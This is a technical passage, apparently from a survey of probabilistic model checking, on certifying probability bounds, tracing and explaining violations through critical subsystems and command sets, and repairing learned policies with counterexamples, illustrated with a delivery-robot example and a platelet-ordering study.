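Solvers work with rounded numbers, so their output may violate an inequality by a tiny amount. SWITSS therefore lets the user set a tolerance. Its checker accepts any vector that satisfies the inequalities up to that tolerance, so the result is no longer a proof.

Checking a bound with a numerical tolerance can go badly wrong. The robot at the crossing, from the discussion of value iteration, crashes with probability 10⁻⁷ in each step and 0.5 overall. An upper bound z on the overall crash probability must satisfy z ≥ 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 2 · 10⁻⁷) · z, which holds only for z ≥ 0.5. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, z = 0 also passes, and the checker would confirm that the robot never crashes.

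It is better to choose numbers with some slack and check them in exact fractions. The vector (0.08, 0.1, 0.05) has slack in its first two comparisons. Careful rounding also works for the fractions in y, because (1.11, 0.555, 0) satisfies all the conditions exactly and still proves a crash probability of at least 0.111.

### Fixed-point certificates and a verified checker

Chatterjee and colleagues check everything in exact fractions and drop the assumption that no policy can loop for ever. For a lower bound under some policy, a certificate x should have, in every state s, at least one action a with x(s) ≤ avg(s, a). If the robot could wait in s0, this condition alone would allow x(s0) = 1, the same false solution as in the mixed-integer program.

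To rule this out, the certificate includes a second number r(s) for each state, which acts as a distance to the nearest bad state. Bad states have distance 0. In every other state, r(s) must be at least 1 more than the distance of some next state that the robot can reach by an action satisfying the inequality for x. A state with x(s) > 0 must have a finite distance. If x(s0) = 1, only waiting satisfies the inequality, so r(s0) would have to be at least r(s0) + 1, which is impossible for a finite number. With the true value x(s0) = 5/36, the short route also satisfies the inequality, and the distances are 2 for s0 and 1 for s1 and s2.

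Chatterjee and colleagues call these vectors fixed-point certificates, because the true probabilities are a fixed point of the averaging step: another round leaves them unchanged. Storm can produce the vectors with an exact algorithm or with interval iteration. In exact arithmetic, every vector in interval iteration would be a valid certificate, but ordinary rounding makes many of them invalid. They got far more valid certificates by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and by moving each value only part of the way to its new average.

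The checker is a separate program. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that a vector that passes the check establishes the bound, and they generated the checker's code from that formal development. The recipient then has to trust Isabelle and its code generator instead of all of Storm.

They tested the method mainly on a standard collection of verification problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. The exact algorithm or the best version of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 problems. Producing a certificate typically multiplied the exact algorithm's running time by at most 2 and interval iteration's by 1.5 to 4. Runs on models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those above 10 million states usually timed out. The verified checker needed a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for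 a million, and it spent much of that time reading the files. During development, the checks also exposed bugs in the new Storm code.

Other work extends certificates to richer models and requirements. Jantsch, Funke and Baier (2020), in *Minimal witnesses for probabilistic timed automata*, handle models with continuous clocks, which have infinitely many states, by certifying an equivalent finite model. The 2024 paper by Baier and colleagues covers several objectives at once, such as reaching the goal with probability at least 0.9 and meeting an error with probability at most 0.2. The same vector of visits must then satisfy one final inequality per objective. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, add requirements about endless behaviour, for instance that a server answers every request. Their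 certificates also cover the intermediate step of finding the groups of states where a policy can stay for ever.

### What a certificate leaves unproved

A certificate for a violation proves that the subsystem is critical, but it does not prove that the subsystem is the smallest.

More importantly, a certificate only proves something about a list of transition probabilities. If the robot's program contains the labelling error described earlier, so that no state counts as a crash, the vector (0, 0, 0) is a valid certificate that the robot never crashes. Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify the step that builds the MDP from a PRISM program, or the export and reading of the files. A bug in these steps could produce a correct proof about the wrong model. For an induced chain, the recipient also has to trust that the policy takes the listed action in each state.

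The recipient can check part of this independently, and checking a violation takes less work than checking a proof of safety. If an entry of y is zero, its inequality holds automatically, so the recipient only needs the transitions out of states with non-zero entries. For the robot, this means querying the policy in s0 and s1 and looking up two rows of the table. For a subsystem of 900 states, 900 queries are enough, even if the full chain has a million states. A certificate that a policy is safe needs a correct entry for every state the policy can reach, so the recipient would have to rebuild the whole chain to check it.

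## Tracing a violation to the policy, the environment or the requirement

After a violation is confirmed, the next step is to decide what to change. The policy may choose bad actions, the model of the environment may contain wrong numbers, or the requirement may be too strict for any policy to meet.

The best first step is to compute the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve. The model checker computes this as it does the maximum, but takes the smallest weighted average over the actions in each state. For the robot, the minimum is 0.03, which it reaches by taking the long route and driving carefully in the hall. A policy can therefore meet the limit of 0.1, so within this model the violation comes from the policy (short, fast, direct). Every policy would violate a limit of 0.02, so retraining the robot could not help. The vector z = (0.03, 0.056, 0.03) proves that no policy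 can meet that lower limit, because each number is at most the weighted average for every action in its state.

If the limit is unattainable, the engineer can calculate how far the numbers in the model would have to change to make it attainable. A limit of 0.02 becomes attainable if the crash probability for careful driving in the hall falls from 0.03 to 0.02. Lowering the figure for slow driving in the passage also works, but it would have to fall from 0.05 to 0.006, because on the short route the hall alone accounts for a crash probability of 0.017. The hall figure is therefore the first to check. If it came from three crashes in 100 test drives, more drives are worthwhile, because a robot with a true crash rate of 0.02 would have three or more crashes in about a third of such tests. If they confirm the figure, the robot needs a safer action, such as waiting until the hall is empty, or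 the customer has to accept a higher limit.

This test gives different results for the sepsis and bridge policies described earlier. The sepsis policy is already optimal, so no policy in that model could meet a stricter requirement. Because the bridge policy is not optimal, its violation of a stricter limit would be traced to the policy.

A few cautions apply:

- If the robot can stand still for ever, any crash limit is attainable, so the test should include the task, for instance by also requiring the robot to reach the goal with probability at least 0.9. The long, careful policy passes, with 0.97.
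- One good policy is enough to show that a limit is attainable, even if the full MDP is too large to check. Showing that a limit is unattainable requires a bound over all policies.
- The minimum assumes that the policy sees the complete state. A robot with poorer sensors may be unable to achieve it.
- An attainable limit does not prove that the model is right. The crash label might also cover harmless contact with a wall, in which case the requirement needs correcting even though some policy meets it.

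### Replacing one decision at a time

If the policy is at fault, a critical subsystem narrows the search for a repair. In the robot example, the subsystem consists of s0, s1 and the crash state, and contains the decisions short and fast. A repair has to change at least one of these decisions. If both stay the same, every crashing run inside the subsystem keeps its probability, and these probabilities already add up to more than the limit. To see which change works, the engineer replaces one action, keeps the others and checks the policy again.

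| Change to the policy | Crash probability | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/36, about 0.139 | no |
| s0: long instead of short | 0.05 | yes |
| s1: slow instead of fast | 1/18, about 0.056 | yes |
| s2: careful instead of direct | 23/180, about 0.128 | no |

Changing either decision in the subsystem can bring the crash probability within the limit. Which one to change depends on other factors, such as how much time the long route takes. Driving carefully in the hall lowers the crash probability but not enough to meet the limit, as expected for a decision outside the subsystem.

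The engineer can vary the model's numbers in the same way. If driving fast through the passage led to a crash with probability 0.13 instead of 0.2, the original policy would just meet the limit. The 0.2 would therefore have to be too high by about 0.07 to change the verdict.

Testing one replacement at a time can miss a repair that needs two changes. With a limit of 0.04, none of the changes in the table is enough, but combining the long route with careful driving gives 0.03.

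In a chain with thousands of states, checking every replacement separately takes too long. One pass over the solved chain can estimate how much each replacement would lower the crash probability. The estimate is the state's current crash probability minus the weighted average for the alternative action, all multiplied by the expected number of visits to the state. Driving slowly in s1 has a weighted average of 0.05 + 0.2 · 5/36, or 0.078, and the current value is 0.228. The robot visits s1 5/9 times on average, so the estimated drop is 0.083, which is exactly the drop from 5/36 to 1/18. For the long route, the estimate is 0.099 but the true drop is 0.089, because the estimate still counts returns to the start that no longer happen. The estimates are good enough to decide which replacements to check first.

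### Pointing to lines of the program

A subsystem with 900 states is hard to read, and engineers correct a model by editing its program. *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) therefore describes a method, first published in 2013, for finding a smallest critical command set. This is the smallest set of commands that produces a violation without the rest of the program. For the robot's MDP and a limit of 0.1, the set contains the commands for short and fast.

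Ábrahám and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that flips a coin and then processes some data. With longer variable names, it looks like this:

```
module coin
  flipped : bool;  heads : bool;
  [flip]  !flipped          -> 0.5:(flipped'=true)&(heads'=true)
                             + 0.5:(flipped'=true)&(heads'=false);  // c1
  [reset] flipped & !heads  -> 1:(flipped'=false);                  // c2
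  [proc]  flipped           -> 0.99:(flipped'=true)
                             + 0.01:(heads'=true);                  // c3
endmodule
module processor
  done : bool;
  [proc]  !done  -> 1:(done'=true);                                 // c4
  [loop]  done   -> 1:(done'=true);                                 // c5
  [reset] true   -> 1:(done'=false);                                // c6
endmodule
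```

All variables start as false. Commands with the same action name in different modules run together, so processing needs both c3 and c4, and a reset needs both c2 and c6. The bad event is the coin showing heads after processing, and its probability must not exceed 0.4.

The set {c1, c3, c4} is enough for a violation. The coin shows heads with probability 0.5 and keeps showing heads during processing. If it shows tails, c3 turns it to heads by mistake with probability 0.01. The total probability is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.505. No smaller set is enough, because every run to the bad event needs a flip and a processing step.

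When the limit is 0.505 or more, the set must contain every command except c5. Ábrahám and colleagues put this threshold slightly too low, at 0.5. Dehnert, Jansen and colleagues (2014), in *Fast Debugging of PRISM Models*, calculate the 0.505 and show that the three commands still violate a limit of 0.5. The larger set allows a policy to reset after every tails and flip again until heads comes up, which happens with probability 1.

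To correct the program, the engineer has to change at least one command in the set, but the set does not show which one. Wimmer and colleagues have a further step that deletes unnecessary branches, the alternatives after the arrow, from the remaining commands. Without the 0.01 branch, the probability is still 0.5 · 0.99 = 0.495, which is above 0.4. The processing mistake in c3, which a reader would probably suspect first, is therefore not the reason for the violation. The fair coin is enough to exceed the limit, so if the designer wanted a fair coin, the limit is too low.

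Finding a smallest set of commands is NP-complete. Wimmer and colleagues use a mixed-integer program like the one for subsystems, but it minimises the number of commands and lets a policy use a transition only if all the commands that generate it are selected. They tested it on standard protocol models with a limit of ten minutes. In one wireless-network model with 96,419 states and 78 commands, 8 commands were enough, and the solver found them in 2 seconds. In a smaller model with 6,063 states, it found a set of 33 commands but could not prove within the limit that this was the minimum. Deleting branches and unused variable values then reduced the branches from 100 to 31 and the values from 91 to 50.

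Wimmer and colleagues also planted a fault to see whether the method would help locate it. In a protocol for reaching agreement, each process flips a coin to raise or lower a shared counter, which eventually decides the outcome. They made the coin lower the counter with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The smallest set of commands that violates a limit of 0.5 did not include the command that raises the counter. The violation therefore occurs even if the counter never rises, which suggests that something is wrong with the coin. Knowing only that the limit was violated would not have revealed the fault, because the correct protocol also violates it, with a probability of 0.5556. But they already knew where the fault was, and an engineer who did not would still have had to notice the missing command and guess why it was missing.

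### A faster search for command sets

Dehnert and colleagues replaced the mixed-integer program with a MaxSat solver, which looks for true-or-false assignments that satisfy a set of logical conditions and as many optional ones as possible. Their method works as follows:

1. Derive conditions that every smallest set must satisfy. In the coin program, a set that contains c3 must also contain c4, and one that contains c2 must contain c1, because a reset is possible only after a flip.
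2. Let the solver find the smallest set of commands that satisfies the conditions.
3. Delete all other commands and let a model checker compute the maximum probability of the bad event.
4. If it exceeds λ, stop. If not, analyse why the set was insufficient, add a condition that rules it out along with similar sets, and return to step 2.

If the solver proposed {c1} alone, for example, the coin program would stop after the flip. Every way to continue towards the bad event needs c3 and c4, so the new condition requires any set with c1 to contain them too. Because the solver proposes smaller sets first, the first set whose probability of reaching the bad event exceeds λ is a smallest critical command set.

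The next table compares the two methods in Dehnert and colleagues' experiments, which had a time limit of 12 hours. A command is relevant if it occurs on some path from the initial state to a bad state.

| Model | States | Relevant commands | Smallest set | Mixed-integer program | MaxSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 2 processes | 272 | 10 | 9 | over 12 h | 0.08 s |
| Agreement, 4 processes | 43,136 | 20 | 17 | over 12 h | 31 min |
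| Shared data channel | 7,958 | 38 | 36 | 31 s | 2.3 s |
| FireWire leader election | 17,190 | 64 | 24 | 2.6 h | 90 s |
| Wireless network | 6,063 | 42 | 33 | over 12 h | 1.6 s |
| Wireless network | 5,007,670 | 52 | 43 | wrong result | 84 min |

Dehnert and colleagues claim a speed-up of up to five orders of magnitude. This figure depends on runs that the mixed-integer solver did not finish, although the solver often had the right answer. On the smaller wireless model, it found a set of 33 commands within 4 seconds but failed to prove that the set was the minimum. On the larger one, it returned 38 commands, but a model checker showed that these do not violate the requirement. Dehnert and colleagues attribute this to numerical errors. Neither method finished an agreement model with six processes and 1.26 million states.

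The sizes in the table are less encouraging than the times. An engineer who learns that 36 of 38 commands are necessary for a violation still knows very little about where to look. Command sets are most useful when they omit much of the program, as in the FireWire model, or a command that the engineer expected to matter.

### Opening loops on demand

Another way to make a large counterexample readable is to start with a coarse version and add detail only where it helps. Hierarchical counterexamples, which COMICS can produce, apply this approach to loops. The algorithm collapses groups of mutually reachable states, as Andrés and colleagues do, but also looks for smaller groups inside them and works from the innermost outwards.

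Ábrahám and colleagues demonstrate this on the nine-state chain from the comparison of global and local search, where s3 is the bad state. One of its inner groups consists of s6 and s7. From s6 the run goes to s3 or s7 with probability 0.5 each, and from s7 it returns to s6 with probability 0.25. The probability of completing this loop once is 0.125, so the run eventually leaves the group by moving from s6 to s3 with probability 0.5/0.875, or 4/7. The algorithm then collapses the larger group that contains s5, s6 and s7. A run that enters this group at s5 reaches s3 with probability 2/3.

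After all the groups are collapsed, s0 leads to s1 with probability 0.5, to s2 with 0.25 and to s5 with 0.25. Every run that enters s1 or s2 eventually reaches s3. The path s0, s1, s3 has probability 0.5, so it is now a counterexample by itself for a limit of 0.4. To see what happens after s1, an engineer can open the group containing s1 and search again. The group containing s5 can stay closed, because the violation does not depend on it.

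This saves effort if the fault is confined to a few groups, but it helps less in a grid world, where the outermost group may contain nearly the whole chain.

### Ranking causes and drawing fault trees

Halpern and Pearl showed that the everyday test for a cause, whether the outcome would have happened without it, is too simple. If Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her throw breaks the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it anyway. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow the test to be applied under a side condition, in this case that Billy does not throw. Chockler and Halpern used this idea to define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other things that have to change before the outcome depends on the event.

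The robot's decisions can be graded in the same way. With a limit of 0.1, short and fast each have responsibility 1, because changing either removes the violation, and direct has responsibility 0. With a limit of 0.04, short and direct each have responsibility 1/2, because each becomes decisive after the other has changed. Fast now has responsibility 0, because no combination of other changes makes the speed in the passage decisive. A ranking of causes is therefore valid only for the limit used to compute it.

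Debbi and Bourahla, whose work Ábrahám and colleagues summarise, apply this measure to the labels of individual states. They weight each label by multiplying its responsibility by the total probability of the counterexample's paths through that state, and show the user the highest weights first. The ranking depends on the chosen counterexample. In a smallest set of paths, removing any path lowers the total probability to λ or below, so every label that a path depends on has responsibility 1. These labels are then ranked only by the probabilities of the paths. For the robot's two paths, the passage gets a weight of 0.1 and the hall 0.025, although the policy would violate the requirement even without the hall.

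Leitner-Fischer and Leue instead derive fault trees, diagrams that safety engineers already use. The root is the bad event, and each branch is a cause that combines several events and is labelled with the probability of the corresponding paths. The tree also records the order of the events if it matters. The robot's tree would have one branch for taking the short route and then driving fast through the passage, with probability 0.1, and another for taking the short route and then driving direct through the hall, with probability 0.025.

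### Learned policies and the platelet study

All these methods work less well if the policy is a neural network. The PRISM program defines what each action does, but not when the network chooses it. A critical command set may therefore contain the command for driving fast without showing that the fault is driving fast in the passage. The engineer can list the network's decisions in the critical subsystem, but has to find the pattern in them by experiment.

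Gross carried out such experiments with COOL-MC in 2026, on a policy for ordering blood platelets. Platelets keep for only about five days, so ordering too much wastes them and ordering too little risks running out. The model is based on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Its state contains the day of the week, the pending order and the stock in five age classes, up to a total of 30 units. On weekdays the policy can order any number of units that fits into the store. With a network trained by reinforcement learning as the policy, the blood bank ran out of platelets within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps a day) with probability 0.029, and filled the store completely with probability 0.0105.

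This policy meets Gross's example limit of 0.05 for running out. If the limit were 0.01, the attainability test would attribute the violation to the policy, because the lowest possible probability is about 3 · 10⁻¹⁰. The lowest possible probability of a full store is 0, but this is less informative because a blood bank that never orders anything also never fills its store. Model checkers usually optimise one probability at a time, and a single policy may not achieve both minimums.

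To test the effect of the larger orders, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6 and rebuilt the chain. The policy had placed the larger order in 11.8% of its reachable states. The probability of running out fell from 0.029 to 0.0287, and the probability of a full store fell from 0.0105 to 0.0103. Gross concludes that the policy orders 14 units only when there is enough stock for a smaller order to suffice.

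There are other possible explanations. The 11.8% is a share of states, not of days, and the blood bank may rarely be in those states. The network can also order more the day after an order is replaced. It must have done so to some extent, because smaller orders alone cannot make a shortage less likely. The experiment does show that orders of 14 do not cause the shortages and that cutting them to 6 would not repair the policy.

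Another query gives a probability of 0.015 that the store runs out without having held fewer than 5 units earlier. About half of all shortages are therefore sudden. Gross's inference that the other half give staff a warning is too optimistic, because that half includes runs in which the stock fell below 5 units weeks earlier, recovered, and then ran out in one day. To measure how many shortages come with a useful warning, the query should cover only the last few days before the shortage.

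Gross also disconnected the network's inputs one at a time. Disconnecting the number of units in the freshest age class raised the probability of running out by 1,048%, to about 0.33. Yet a network whose input shows no fresh stock should order more. The shortages may therefore come from COOL-MC's rule for unavailable actions, rather than from the policy's reliance on fresh stock. Here the rule would turn any order larger than the store can hold into no order at all. Counting the substitute actions in the new chain would settle which explanation is right.

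Disconnecting the pending-order input had no effect. In the model, the previous order has already arrived and counts as the freshest stock by the time the policy places a new one, so the pending order contains no additional information. This explanation is simpler than Gross's suggestion that the network has learned to work without that input.

The engineer can avoid some of this work by using a policy that people can read. Gross mentions work by Genetti and colleagues (2025), who use an evolutionary algorithm to produce decision trees for managing supply chains. Each decision follows from a short series of if-then rules, and the engineer could use a critical subsystem to find the rule responsible for a violation.

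It is still unclear how much these explanations help in practice. Wimmer, Dehnert and their colleagues measured the sizes of command sets and the time needed to compute them, and Gross measured changes in probabilities. None of the three studies tested whether people find faults faster or more reliably with the results. The biased coin would suit such a test. One group of engineers could receive the program and the verdict, another could also receive the command set, and the experimenters could compare how many in each group find the fault.

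## Repairing a learned policy with counterexamples

A learning algorithm can also use a counterexample without an engineer having to read it. If the robot's policy is a table, correcting a decision means overwriting one entry. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, and a change to its weights that corrects one decision may alter many others. Researchers therefore repair such policies in a loop:

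1. Check the policy, and stop if it meets the requirement.
2. Extract information about the violation.
3. Use that information to change the policy, usually by further training.
4. Return to step 1.

The methods differ in what information the learner receives in step 3 and in whether the loop must eventually end. In all of them, a policy that passes the check meets the requirement in the model, however the learner arrived at it. This guarantee doesn't depend on the counterexamples, which can only shorten the loop or improve the final policy.

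Repair is useful if the policy must also perform a task that the model does not specify, if it has access to only part of the state, or if the induced chain is small enough to check but the full MDP is not. If the requirement is all that matters and the full MDP fits into memory, the model checker can compute a suitable policy directly, without a repair loop.

### Steering the search for a reward

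In apprenticeship learning, a program observes an expert's demonstrations of a task, infers a reward function that would explain them, and computes a policy that maximises this reward. Demonstrations rarely show how the task can fail. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) illustrates the problem with an agent on an 8-by-8 grid that contains some unsafe cells. The expert's policy enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6%, but all 10,000 demonstrations came from runs that avoided these cells. The learned policy treated the unsafe cells like other low-reward cells and entered one with probability 82.6%.

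The method describes each state by a list of features, such as its distance from certain landmarks, and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them. Let w be the list of weights and μ(π) the list of expected feature totals over a run of policy π, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward of π is then w · μ(π). The original algorithm, by Abbeel and Ng, finds the weights under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far by the greatest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the earlier ones, and repeats both steps until the margin is small.

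Zhou and Li add counterexamples as negative examples. If a new policy violates the requirement, COMICS extracts a counterexample c, and the program computes the feature totals μ(c) of its paths. The next weights w, whose length may not exceed 1, maximise the smallest value of

w · [k · (μ(expert) − μ(π)) + (1 − k) · (μ(π′) − μ(c))]

over all safe policies π and π′ and all counterexamples c found so far. The part with the expert favours imitation, and the part with the counterexample favours features that are more common in safe policies than in failing runs. The number k, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

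For the robot, suppose there are two features, being in the passage and being in the hall, and that later steps count as much as earlier ones. In the counterexample with path probabilities 0.1 and 0.025, the passage accounts for four fifths of the probability and the hall for one fifth, so μ(c) is (0.8, 0.2). The safe policy (long, careful) has totals (0, 1). The difference is (−0.8, 0.8), so with k = 0 the best weights are about −0.71 for the passage and 0.71 for the hall. A policy that maximises this reward takes the long route and meets the requirement. But the learner can only use a counterexample to learn distinctions that the features express. Neither feature depends on the robot's speed, so the reward can't make it drive slowly through the passage.

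The algorithm starts with k = 1, which is pure imitation. After each unsafe policy, it moves k towards a lower limit, which is initially 0. In the experiments, each move halved the distance. After a safe policy, the algorithm sets the lower limit to the current k and resets k to 1. If k comes within 0.00001 of the lower limit and the policy is still unsafe, the algorithm returns the safe policy whose feature totals are closest to the expert's.

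The algorithm starts with a safe policy, so it always has one to return. The starting policy can be very poor, such as staying in the first cell of the grid. Zhou and Li prove that the loop ends and that the result is safe and at least as close to the expert as the starting policy. With their settings, however, the proof only guarantees that the lower limit rises at most 200,000 times, so they stopped after 50 rounds.

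On the grid, the method reduced the probability of entering an unsafe cell to 19.0% when the bound was 20%, and to 4.2% when it was 5%. Zhou and Li also tested it on two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, a cart must keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, and the requirement limits the probability that the pole leans too far while the cart is off-centre. In mountain car, a car has 66 steps to build momentum and reach a hilltop, with speed limits near both ends of the track.

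| Task | Bound | Probability of violation | Average steps | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (more steps are better) | none | 49.1% | 165 | 2 |
| | 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 |
| | 25% | 9.3% | 136 | 14 |
| | 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 |
| | 15% | 6.9% | 118 | 22 |
| | 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 |
| | 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 |
| Mountain car (fewer steps are better) | none | 69.2% | 54 | 50 |
| | 60% | 43.4% | 57 | 9 |
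| | 50% | 47.2% | 55 | 17 |
| | 40% | 29.3% | 61 | 26 |
| | 30% | 18.9% | 64 | 17 |
| | 20% | 4.9% | never arrives | 40 |

Every policy learned with a bound meets that bound. For bounds from 30% to 10%, cart-pole performance is 18% to 28% lower than with plain apprenticeship learning, though Zhou and Li call it comparable. Some of this loss comes from the search rather than the requirement, since the policy found for the 10% bound keeps the pole up for 136 steps, longer than the policies found for the 15%, 20% and 30% bounds, which it also meets. It makes sense to run the algorithm with several bounds and keep the best policy that meets the required one.

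The violation probabilities are for an MDP that Zhou and Li estimated from sampled data, while the step counts come from the simulator. Extracting counterexamples added little to the running time. On a grid with 1,024 states, it took 0.035 seconds per round, compared with 3.1 seconds for the check.

Listing enough paths can take a long time when the bound is high, so Zhou and Li suggest extracting the counterexample for a lower bound. These paths may not prove that the policy violates the actual requirement, but the learner only needs examples of failing runs. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022) extends the method to several agents that share an environment.

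### Choosing what to retrain on

In many tasks, the policy receives only an observation, such as the obstacles within sight, and several states can produce the same one. Such tasks are modelled as partially observable MDPs (POMDPs). Finding a policy that meets a probability bound in a POMDP is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Checking a given policy with finite memory only requires analysing an ordinary Markov chain. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a recurrent neural network to propose policies. The network's actions can depend on earlier observations. A model checker then tests each proposed policy.

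The training data come from a teacher policy that uses the full state. The program computes a good teacher policy for the underlying MDP, simulates it, and records only the observations and actions. The network then learns to predict the teacher's actions.

The network's internal state consists of real numbers, so it doesn't directly give a finite chain. In 2019 the researchers wrote the memory rule by hand, for example by switching to a new memory state whenever an observation recurs. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, automated this step. They insert a small network that converts the internal state into a list of entries, each −1, 0 or 1, and simulate the modified network. Every distinct list in the simulation becomes a memory state, and they record which memory state follows which. This produces a finite-state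 controller, and a model checker can handle its chain of pairs (s, m). The verdict applies to this controller, not the original network, so the engineer should deploy the controller.

When a controller fails the check, the model checker has already computed the probability of the bad event from every state. Carr and colleagues call a state critical if this probability is above a cut-off. In the 2019 paper, a decision is critical if it may lead to a critical state. With a cut-off of 0.1, the robot's critical states are s0, s1 and the crash state. The decisions short and fast are critical, and so is direct, because it can lead to a crash. A smallest critical subsystem, however, contains only the decisions short and fast.

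Carr and colleagues call this set of decisions a counterexample, but it does not prove a violation. They note that it may be non-empty even if the policy meets the requirement. The definition also does not account for how often a run visits a state, so the set can include decisions in dangerous states that the policy almost never reaches. They use the set to choose the situations in which the network needs more training.

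A linear program then improves the action probabilities for each observation with a critical decision. Suppose that the robot cannot distinguish two junctions, A and B. Turning left leads to a crash with probability 0.3 at A and 0.05 at B, and turning right with probability 0.1 at A and 0.25 at B. If the robot turns left with probability x, it crashes with probability 0.1 + 0.2x from A and 0.25 − 0.2x from B. The larger of these values is smallest at x = 0.375, where both are 0.175. Always turning left would give 0.3 in the worse junction, and always turning right 0.25. (The 2019 paper defines critical states for an event to avoid but prints a program that raises the event's probability, so a programmer has to reverse the direction.)

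The calculation uses the probabilities of the next states under the old policy, so an improvement at one observation may not improve the policy as a whole. Carr and colleagues use the calculation only to generate data. They start new simulated runs in the critical states, follow the improved action probabilities, and retrain the network on the recorded observations and actions.

More data will not help if the controller has too little memory. In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) use the average entropy of the controller's choices in the critical states to decide whether to add data or memory. Entropy is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if it takes all actions equally often. Above 0.5, they treat the choices as arbitrary and generate more data. At or below 0.5, they add memory.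 The 2020 paper states both this rule and its reverse, so the 2021 version is the one to follow.

Their small example shows a weakness of the test. An agent starts in one of three states with the same observation, and it needs memory to reach its target with probability 0.9. A controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3 and has entropy 0, so the test correctly leads to adding memory. But in the three sample training runs, the teacher goes up twice and down twice when it sees this observation. A controller without memory that copied these frequencies would have entropy 1. The test would then lead to collecting more data, although the controller needs memory.

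Each of the 2021 experiments ran for ten rounds to maximize the probability of success. In the navigation task, an agent with limited sight has to cross a grid without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. In the slippery task, the agent has to keep travelling between two cells on ground where it may slide sideways. PRISM-POMDP, the comparison tool, approximates the set of the agent's possible beliefs about its position.

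| Task and grid length | States | Extracted controller | Time | PRISM-POMDP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 | 333 | 0.80 | 123 s | 0.84 | 74 s |
| Navigation, 4 | 1,088 | 0.92 | 160 s | 0.93 | 1,035 s |
| Navigation, 5 | 2,725 | 0.95 | 312 s | out of memory | |
| Navigation, 30 | 4,045,840 | 0.97 | 17 h | out of memory | |
| Slippery, 4 | 460 | 0.80 | 180 s | 0.90 | 5 s |
| Slippery, 10 | 2,980 | 0.98 | 281 s | out of memory | |

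The learned controllers are worse on the smallest problems, but the method handles models that the other tool cannot. For the largest grids, the network was trained on data from smaller ones. On the navigation grid of length 5, training took 66% of the time and model checking less than 1%, so a signal that saved a round of training would be worth computing even if it took much more computation than the check.

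The number of critical states fell over the rounds as the success probability rose. This is weak evidence that the choice of data helped, because states stop being critical when their probabilities improve, whatever the cause.

The teacher also limits what the network can learn. In RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover can inspect rocks before drilling, the 2019 version performed worse than a conventional solver. The teacher had access to the full state, including which rocks were good, so it never inspected any, and the training data contained no inspections. Starting more runs in critical states cannot add an action that the teacher never takes.

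*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents the same cycle of extracting, checking and retraining. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, also combines finite-state controllers with learning.

### Initial states as counterexamples

If the environment is deterministic, a single run can refute the policy. Boetius and Leue (2024) consider this case in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*. Their model has a set of initial states, and a counterexample is one from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. The initial state is enough to specify the run because the policy and the environment determine everything that follows.

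The repair has to change the network's weights so that these runs become safe. Training on the runs directly is difficult, because each test of new weights requires a simulation, and the gradients that guide training can become extremely large when the same network acts many times in a row. Boetius and Leue therefore train a safety critic, a second model that predicts the lowest safety score on the run from a given state. A negative score means that the run becomes unsafe. The repair works as follows:

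1. Find initial states from which the policy becomes unsafe and add them to a list.
2. Train the critic until it gives a negative score to every state on the list from which the policy is still unsafe.
3. Train the policy to earn as much reward as possible while the critic gives every state on the list a score of at least 0.
4. Test the real runs from these states, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until all of them are safe.
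5. Search for new counterexamples, and start again if there are any.

Step 4 is necessary because the policy may satisfy the critic without becoming safe. The search in step 5 can use a verifier, which finds a counterexample whenever one exists, or a falsifier, which may miss some. If the loop ends because a verifier finds no counterexample, the final policy is safe, but a falsifier finding none does not prove that it is.

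The loop may go on forever, even with a verifier. Boetius and Leue describe how the critic can stop recognising the failures of the original policy as it learns to recognise those of the changed policy. The policy can then return to its original weights, and the cycle repeats. Keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this particular cycle. If there are finitely many initial states and steps 2 to 4 always succeed, the outer loop must end, because every new counterexample is a state that was not yet on the list. These steps are not guaranteed to succeed, and the paper reports no experiments showing how often they do.

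The method does not apply directly to probability bounds. The delivery robot has only one initial state, s0, so every unsafe policy would have the same counterexample, which would show that the policy fails but not where it fails.

### Feedback to a language model

In Gross's weight-space programming, described earlier, the language model can also repair the network it wrote. It first receives the PRISM program and the requirement. In an optional second step, called dataset repair, it receives the states where the network's actions differ from a list of optimal actions, and it edits the weights. Storm then checks the network. If the network fails, the language model receives feedback and edits the weights.

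This feedback contains the computed probability, the threshold and the best result so far. It also lists the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states. States in which the network chose an unavailable action are listed first, and a random sample fills the rest. The feedback also includes one simulated run of at most 60 steps. It does not identify the states that cause the violation, and Gross did not extract a minimal counterexample.

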